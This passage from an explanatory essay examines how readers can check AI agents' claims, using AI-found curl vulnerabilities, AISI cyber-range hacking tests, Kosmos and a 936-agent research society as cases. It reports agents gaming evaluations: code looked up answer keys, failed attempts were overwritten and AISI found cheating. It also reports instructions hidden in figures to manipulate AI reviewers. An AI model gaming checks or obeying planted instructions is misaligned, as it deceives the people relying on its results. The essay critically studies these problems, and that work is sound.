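| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% rate is based on the firms' judgment, not the maintainers'. It includes flaws already reported by others and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the code is hard to reach or the attack is outside what the project claims to withstand. The firms have reviewed only about one in six candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the more serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms checking them. An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer replied.

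Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported findings so far. That is a lower limit on the share they accept, since many patches are still to come.

The curl project published its own verdicts on one batch. On 5 November an Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The service rated one as MEDIUM and the rest as LOW. Stenberg reports what the maintainers decided:

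| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these came with advice that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Even so, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem, close to the security firms' 94%. But the maintainers considered only 11% to be vulnerabilities. A reader who sees "94% true positives" could easily think it means that 94% of the findings were vulnerabilities.

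The 11% may not be typical. curl is unusually well tested, and the project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The same finding might have been rated LOW a year earlier. This is a good reason to report the number of reproduced bugs separately from the number of vulnerabilities, and to say who decided which bugs were vulnerabilities.

### Checking a flaw while it is still secret

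The best evidence for a flaw often gives an attacker most of what they need to exploit it. If only the research group uses its parser, this isn't a problem, because the agent can give the group the file and the group can fix the code. But if the parser is a free library that thousands of services use, publishing the file would let everyone check the claim and would also help attackers target every service that hasn't updated.

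In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company gave only about 50 organisations access to it. Anthropic also withheld the details of nearly all the flaws, because more than 99% of them had no patch yet. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the public had to take most of the announcement on trust.

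The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to release a fix, and then publishes the details. Until the details are published, only the maintainers can recompute the claim. curl did this for its HIGH-severity flaw, withholding the specifics until the fixed version came out on 14 October.

Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but it lets more people check the reports and fixes. The maintainers were also struggling to handle everything in private. Secrecy ends anyway once a fix appears, because researchers with AI tools immediately start looking for similar mistakes that the fix missed.

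A third party can check a security flaw before its details are public. Anthropic's outside firms reproduce each finding they review, so readers can rely on the firms instead of on Claude. However, Anthropic chose the firms, and readers can't repeat their work until the details are released.

### A hash now and the report later

Anthropic also publishes a list of hashes, which had 7,349 entries at the beginning of November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each entry is the hash of a document containing the finding's description, the affected version of the code, the steps to reproduce the finding, the severity ratings and a hash of the demonstration file. Anthropic keeps the document secret at first and normally publishes it when the secret period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one on the list.

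A match proves that the document existed in exactly this form when the hash became public. This can settle who had a finding first, or show that nobody rewrote a vague report after the fix came out. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, because a false report can be hashed in the same way.

The commitment dates in the list come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outside copy of the list, such as one in a web archive, is better evidence of when a hash was published. Someone could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the three that were right. Anthropic's rules make this harder to hide, because it keeps every hash on the list and marks the ones it withdraws. In November the company's total of reported findings fell, partly because many turned out to be duplicates.

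If the group wanted to do the same for (D), it should add a long random string to its document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could hash likely sentences about the parser until one matched.

### Proving that a flaw exists without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can go further than a hash and establish that the flaw is real. Let P be the program and let D(P, x) equal 1 if the detector finds a memory error when P runs on the file x. The finder proves the statement

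"I know a file x for which D(P, x) = 1"

without revealing x. The checker needs only the proof and the public code of P. Cheesecloth, a research system from 2023, produced such proofs for known flaws in older versions of real programs, including Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

A finder whom a software company ignores could use such a proof to convince the company's customers that the flaw exists without giving them the means to exploit it. But the proof covers only the statement about P, so if P is the parser alone, it doesn't show that an outsider can reach the flaw through the upload page. The finder could include the whole service in P, but the proof would then require much more computation. The proof adds little for the maintainers, because they need the file itself to repair the flaw.

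Even a perfect proof reveals that this version of the program has a flaw worth looking for. That matters more now that attackers can use AI agents to search for it. Having a security firm reproduce the flaw in confidence will often be simpler.

### "The audit found nothing"

Suppose the group fixes the parser and the agent then writes, "A security audit found no further flaws." That could easily be true of the audit, but readers will probably take it to mean that the service is safe, which is a claim about every possible attack.

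The AI Cyber Challenge gave no points for declaring a program free of flaws. It gave points for rejecting false alerts, but three of the seven teams, including the top two, never rejected an alert. They confirmed an alert when they had evidence for it and otherwise gave no verdict, since failing to trigger a flaw is weak evidence that it isn't there.

An agent can still make a lot of its work recomputable by supplying its test files and listing the tools it ran, with their versions, settings and running times. A checker can then measure coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests executed. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests can't reveal a crash in code that never ran, but they can also miss one in code that did. For example, if the parser divides by the number of patients in a file, every ordinary file executes that line, but only a file with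 no patients makes it fail.

A better test is to plant some flaws and see how many the audit finds. Somebody independent of the agent should plant them, and the agent shouldn't know where they are. Suppose it finds 15 out of 20. If a real flaw is equally hard to find, it has about a one in four chance of escaping. If the agent finds all 20, the group can be 95% confident that the detection rate for flaws like these is above

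0.05^(1/20) ≈ 86%.

Most of the uncertainty is about how well the planted flaws represent real ones. Planted flaws may be easier to find, and testing an agent on planted memory errors can't show whether it would notice that one clinic can open another's files.

curl's history shows how little a nearly empty result can mean. In May 2026 the project received a scan by Mythos. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) gives its size as 178,000 lines of code. It led to one confirmed vulnerability of low severity. As SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports, some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, and others that curl was very secure. The scan alone couldn't settle this, because nobody knew how many flaws there were to find. Not long afterwards, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and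 in the autumn Anthropic's scanner turned up the HIGH flaw. Unless all of these were in new code, the May scan had missed some of them.

### A test that outsiders cannot rerun

Claims about what a model can do are often harder to check than the flaws it finds. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-protected company, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

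GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, the best model solved a much easier range in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI. Chance can hardly explain the difference between the models, though 12 successes out of 12 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

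Outsiders can't repeat the test because they have neither the simulated network nor copies of the models with the safeguards against hacking switched off, as they were for these runs. Releasing both would give everyone a hacking tool and a place to practise with it. Readers therefore have to trust that the network was as well protected as AISI describes, that AISI's logs are complete, and that the models really broke in rather than exploiting a fault in the test.

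The last of these is a serious possibility. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models a head start in the Zero Energy test. AISI's disclosure of the error gives readers some reason to trust the rest of its account, but they have to rely on AISI's own assessment of how much the error mattered.

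No security team was watching the network, so the result doesn't establish that the models could break into a company whose staff would notice and respond. Thesis9 also points out that the result doesn't show what someone could do with the public version, which has its safeguards on.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any in the top category. These results show a change in the same direction as AISI's, but they provide little evidence about whether Zero Energy itself was a fair test.

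A second institute could rerun the original test under a confidentiality agreement. AISI has already evaluated another model, Kimi K3, jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI. If CAISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on its own copy of Zero Energy and got the same result, readers would no longer depend on AISI's logs alone. CAISI's staff could also inspect the network and judge how well protected it was.

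## Claims that still rest on trust

Claim (F), "The remaining risk is low", comes with nothing to run or inspect. Suppose the group asks the agent what it means. It replies that no outsider is likely to reach the patients' records in the next year, because the patch closed the only serious way in and the latest scan was clean. A reader who accepts this answer, and the details behind it, accepts claims of several kinds:

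| Kind | Example | Why nobody can recompute it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No outsider will reach the records in the next year | The year hasn't happened yet |
| Causal assumption | The patch is what keeps attackers out | Nobody can observe the same year without the patch |
| Physical measurement | The backup disk was in a locked cabinet on 3 December | A file can record what somebody saw, but nobody can look again at that moment |
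| Interpretation | The clean scan means that the code is sound | A scan that misses flaws gives the same result |
| Value judgment | A 2% chance of a leak is acceptable | The answer depends on what people care about |
| Motive or reasoning | The agent rated the risk low because the upload page requires a login | The explanation is one more output of the same model |

Some of these claims include a part that anyone can compute. If the chance of a leak is 2% and a leak would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000. The $500,000 is harder to check because it is a price put on strangers reading a patient's diary, and the patients may choose a different price from the group.

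The agent's reasoning is also partly testable. A log may include the text the model wrote before answering, but it can't establish that this text led to the answer. The group could give the model the same case without the login. If the model still rates the risk as low, the login probably wasn't the reason. This result is evidence about how the model usually behaves, and only indirect evidence about the original run.

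### What partly replaces recomputation

Replication is the best substitute for recomputing physical measurements, and it also helps with causal claims. For example, a second person can look in a cabinet today, and a second trial can test whether a treatment works on other patients.

Preregistration helps with interpretation because researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, so they can't pick the best of sixteen analyses afterwards. With agents, the order needs better proof, because an agent that already has the data can try every analysis before writing the plan. The group should publish a hash of the plan before the agent gets access to the data.

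Forecasts become checkable later if they include a number and a date. "Low" has neither, so the agent should say something like "a 2% chance of a breach by 5 December 2027". A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the agent really believes that the chance is q, its expected score is

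q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. An agent that believes the risk is 10% can expect a score of 0.090 if it says so and 0.096 if it says 2%, so shading the number makes its expected score worse.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an agent's forecast was accurate. Suppose the agent forecasts a 2% chance that a service will be breached within a year. A year without a breach is 98% likely if the forecast is right, and still 90% likely if the true risk is 10%. A record of past forecasts and outcomes is much more informative. If the agent has given the same 2% forecast for 200 similar services, about four breaches would fit it and about twenty would not. Even then, the 200 outcomes aren't fully independent, because one flaw in a shared library could cause many breaches at once.

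Anyone can recompute a forecasting record from dated forecasts and outcomes, but the record may not belong to the agent that made the new forecast. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that agents, unlike people, can be copied or replaced. If a provider updates the model, the old record is weak evidence about the new version. An owner could also run 100 copies that guess at random on six yes-or-no questions. One or two of them would probably get all six right, and the owner could advertise only those.

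Liability gives somebody a reason to be careful, but an agent has no money or career to lose, so a person or company has to be liable instead. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) argues that responsibility for a paper's claims must for now stay with its human authors, and tests whether they understand their own papers well enough to check them. An author uploads a manuscript and answers questions about it under supervision. In a study of 31 researchers, the automated scores separated papers that participants had written from papers they hadn't with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen paper of their own would score higher than one by somebody else about 90% of the time. An author who fails probably couldn't have checked the paper, but a pass isn't evidence that any checking took place.

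### Kosmos

One evaluation compared an agent's calculations with its interpretations. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a research agent that takes a dataset and a goal, works for up to 12 hours, and cites code or a publication for every statement in its reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the agent's code or citations. The published percentages fit these counts:

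| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The synthesis figure is based on only nineteen statements, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 77%. The interval is also calculated as if the statements were independent, although they come from only three reports, which the team chose as representative. The system is more than a year old, and current models may do better on all three kinds. The gap is still plausible, because Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tended to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

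Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found that some building blocks of DNA and RNA had decreased while related products had increased. Its figures for the amounts closely matched the original scientists' analysis. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making more from scratch. But the data contained only the amounts at one moment, which don't show how fast the cells were making new material. Mitchener and colleagues say that this part of the conclusion can't be definitive.

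Another finding was that the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring in the heart. The method, Mendelian randomization, compares people whose genes give them more or less of the protein, much as a trial compares randomly assigned groups. The team repeated the analysis independently on the same data. Rerunning the analysis can confirm the estimate, but it can't establish that the genes affect the heart only through the protein, which the causal claim also requires.

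Replication was more informative for a finding about ageing brain cells. The team tested the finding on another research group's data and found the same pattern with a smaller effect, probably in part because that group used a different laboratory technique.

Part of the estimate of how much work Kosmos saves can be recomputed. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and does 166 analyses. At 15 minutes a paper and two hours an analysis, that is 707 hours, or about 4.1 months of an expert's time. The estimate also assumes that an expert would have needed to read 1,500 papers, which is a matter of opinion.

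### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a much larger and newer study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, had agents check one another. It appeared in November 2026, and Maier (2026) describes the project in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

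Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. Many agents also found mistakes in their own work. Of the 62 in the first laboratory, 20 issued public corrections before their studies came out. Maier and Torres describe the full archive as public. Anyone who wants to repeat the audits should first confirm that the archive contains the raw outputs and not only their checksums.

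The agents did worse when they judged papers by reading them. One laboratory founded a journal whose referees saw only the text. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, itself an agent, said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so an objection from them hardly changed the odds that a draft was broken.

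Reading the code worked better. During a pause in the refereeing, the editor inspected the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

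A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned a study's main conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120). Some judgments can therefore become recomputable where data and code exist. For example, a referee's opinion that "this result may depend on the choice of test questions" can be tested by changing the questions and rerunning the analysis.

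The worst problem was misinterpretation of null results. Of 552 abstracts that reported them, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. In Costa's invented trial, treated patients scored 3% lower (p = 0.4), with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% higher to 10% lower. That result is compatible with no effect, but also with a 10% reduction. If an agent concludes from it that "the treatment has no effect", a reader can rerun the agent's script and get the same 3% and p-value, but the conclusion is still unsupported.

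### Whether AI reviewers can check judgments

If AI reviewers were reliable enough, a reader could give them the claims that no script can check. They have quickly become better at finding definite mistakes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed such reviewers because their project had generated 1,000 economics papers with AI, too many to check by hand. On their benchmark, CRED, the best models found about 83% of the planted errors in February 2026 and 99% in July. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold.

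The 99% recall, or share of errors found, is for papers with one error each, and recall drops when a paper has several. The reviewers' stated confidence is too unreliable to decide when a person can skip a paper. The precision test, which measures how many reported errors are real, used an earlier model, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. Precision matters because a reviewer that finds 99% of errors could still give mostly false warnings. If it raises two false alarms per paper and one paper in five contains an error, 100 papers will produce about 20 correct warnings and 200 false ones.

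Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they may not fit the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into conference papers. People who read a sample of 50 contradictions thought that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences.

Benchmark designers also tend to plant errors that are visible on the page. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and had to start again because the first set was too easy. In the harder set, the best system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, such as the deletion of one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. The 42 patients missing from (A) are also an omission. Nobody knows how common each kind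 of error is in real papers, so a score of 71 out of 100 can't be converted into the share of real errors that a system would catch.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve systems and measured false alarms, which were below 10% for most of them. They planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading and 91% when it could also run code. They deliberately left out questions of significance and novelty, which are harder to quantify. Nobody can plant an error in those judgments because there is no agreed right answer.

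Researchers can only compare AI reviewers' judgments with one another's or with people's, and the agreement is poor. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four of them rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while the other two rated only 7% to 17% that highly. They also disagreed about which papers were better. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. Two reviewers nearly always gave a paper the same rating when they rated it again, but one was generous and the other strict.

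Panels of models don't solve this. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models together did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to people's. Nine AI decision-makers then chose which papers to accept. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when working from AI reviews and on 5.8% when working from human reviews. Correlated errors are again a likely reason.

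People aren't a perfect standard either, and some of the models' extra criticisms may be right. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly object to different paragraphs, which is a good reason to use both.

Training on human ratings can bring a model closer to experts' opinions. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Standard AI evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on those ratings beat the best standard models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. But the model learned scientists' preferences, and the same survey found that scientists prefer ideas similar to their own.

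AI reviewers can also be manipulated. Torres describes cases in which people hid instructions to them inside published figures. An AI reviewer's opinion of (F) is therefore a second piece of testimony. It is useful if the reviewer has a good record on similar questions, and most useful if it leads to something the group can run.

### Should people rely only on claims with artifacts?

Given all this, a cautious reader might decide to ignore every claim that comes without a checkable artifact. The argument for doing so has four premises:

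1. A recomputed claim needs no trust in the agent.
2. People can put the claims that matter in this form.
3. Checking costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. The demand for artifacts won't push agents toward what is checkable and away from what matters.

The first premise is nearly true. Once somebody has rerun the script for (A), nobody has to trust the agent about whether it prints 12.4%. Readers still have to trust other things, including the checking tools, which can fail, as OpenAI's audit of faulty coding tests shows. A passing check may also lack fidelity, as with the 42 patients. But people can test for both problems without the agent. The harder problem is that the agent chooses what to report. It could deliver ten claims that can all be recomputed and leave out an eleventh that would change the reader's mind. The best reply is that the reader can list the questions before the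 agent starts and then notice if an answer is missing, though this only works for questions the reader thinks of.

The second premise is false as a general statement. The group's decision about whether to keep the service running, for example, depends on a forecast and a value judgment. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's testimony. The premise does hold in more cases than it used to, because agents can now produce artifacts that once required too much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that once took experts years.

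Ignoring every claim that can't be recomputed could even leave the reader worse informed. *The Limits of Verifiability* (Lizzeri, Lou and Perego, 2026) models an adviser who knows more than the available evidence can prove. In the model, requiring evidence makes the adviser more credible but limits what the adviser can say. The requirement helps when the adviser's and listener's interests differ enough, and hurts when they are close enough. Suppose an agent's scan is clean, but the agent has noticed some odd code that it can't yet make fail. If it could report only what the reader can recompute, it would have to leave out the odd code, and the reader would be less worried than they should be.

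When a group doesn't know how closely an agent's interests match its own, it has a fair reason to assume the worst and reject unsupported reassurance. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to reject an unsupported warning, which usually takes little work to investigate. Lizzeri and colleagues also find that unproven statements can add context when the evidence is misleading. The group can therefore require artifacts wherever possible and still read claims without them, as long as the agent marks those claims as unsupported.

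The third premise depends on the claim. A check is worth running if

p · d · L > c + n · h,

where p is the chance that there is an error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of the check, n the number of warnings and h the cost of dealing with each one. Running the check is often nearly free. The agents' journal spent $52.65 on 1,408 reviews, or about four cents each. In Litvak's test, the best system cost 30 cents a paper, but it also made about 51 comments on each. If a person needs five minutes per comment, at $60 an hour, the comments cost $255. With a 10% chance of an error and a 71% chance of finding it, the check pays off only if the error would cost more than about $3,600.

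Large-scale checks have the same problem. Schwartz and colleagues flagged discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles, and one person spending an hour on each would need about 20 months to check them all. The defender can reply that n is small for the simplest checks. Rerunning a script or looking up a reference usually gives one clear result, and the group can reserve the more demanding reviews for claims that could harm patients. With that restriction, the third premise seems right.

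The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the 936 agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier gives figures for continual learning, the study of how AI systems can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human-written papers from leading conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. Such diagnoses are easy to check but often of little interest to anyone else.

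This doesn't prove that the demand for checkable numbers caused the difference. The agents may have been less inventive, and a comparison with accepted conference papers favours the humans. Controlled trials in the same project are better evidence about incentives. In those trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less.

*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested drew more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices, which hold supporting details. Human reviewers drew 8.4% of their criticisms from appendices in earlier years and 27.6% after the newer models came out. An agent that learns from such reviews will probably spend its effort on the appendix.

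The best reply is that people decide what to reward. Once agents earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, other agents cited negative results just as often. If a group sets the question itself, the agent also has less room to replace it with an easier one. But this requires somebody to keep asking whether the question was worth answering, and no artifact can settle that. For (F), the group could accept an answer without proof if it gives a probability and a date, lists its assumptions, and names a person accountable for the decision.
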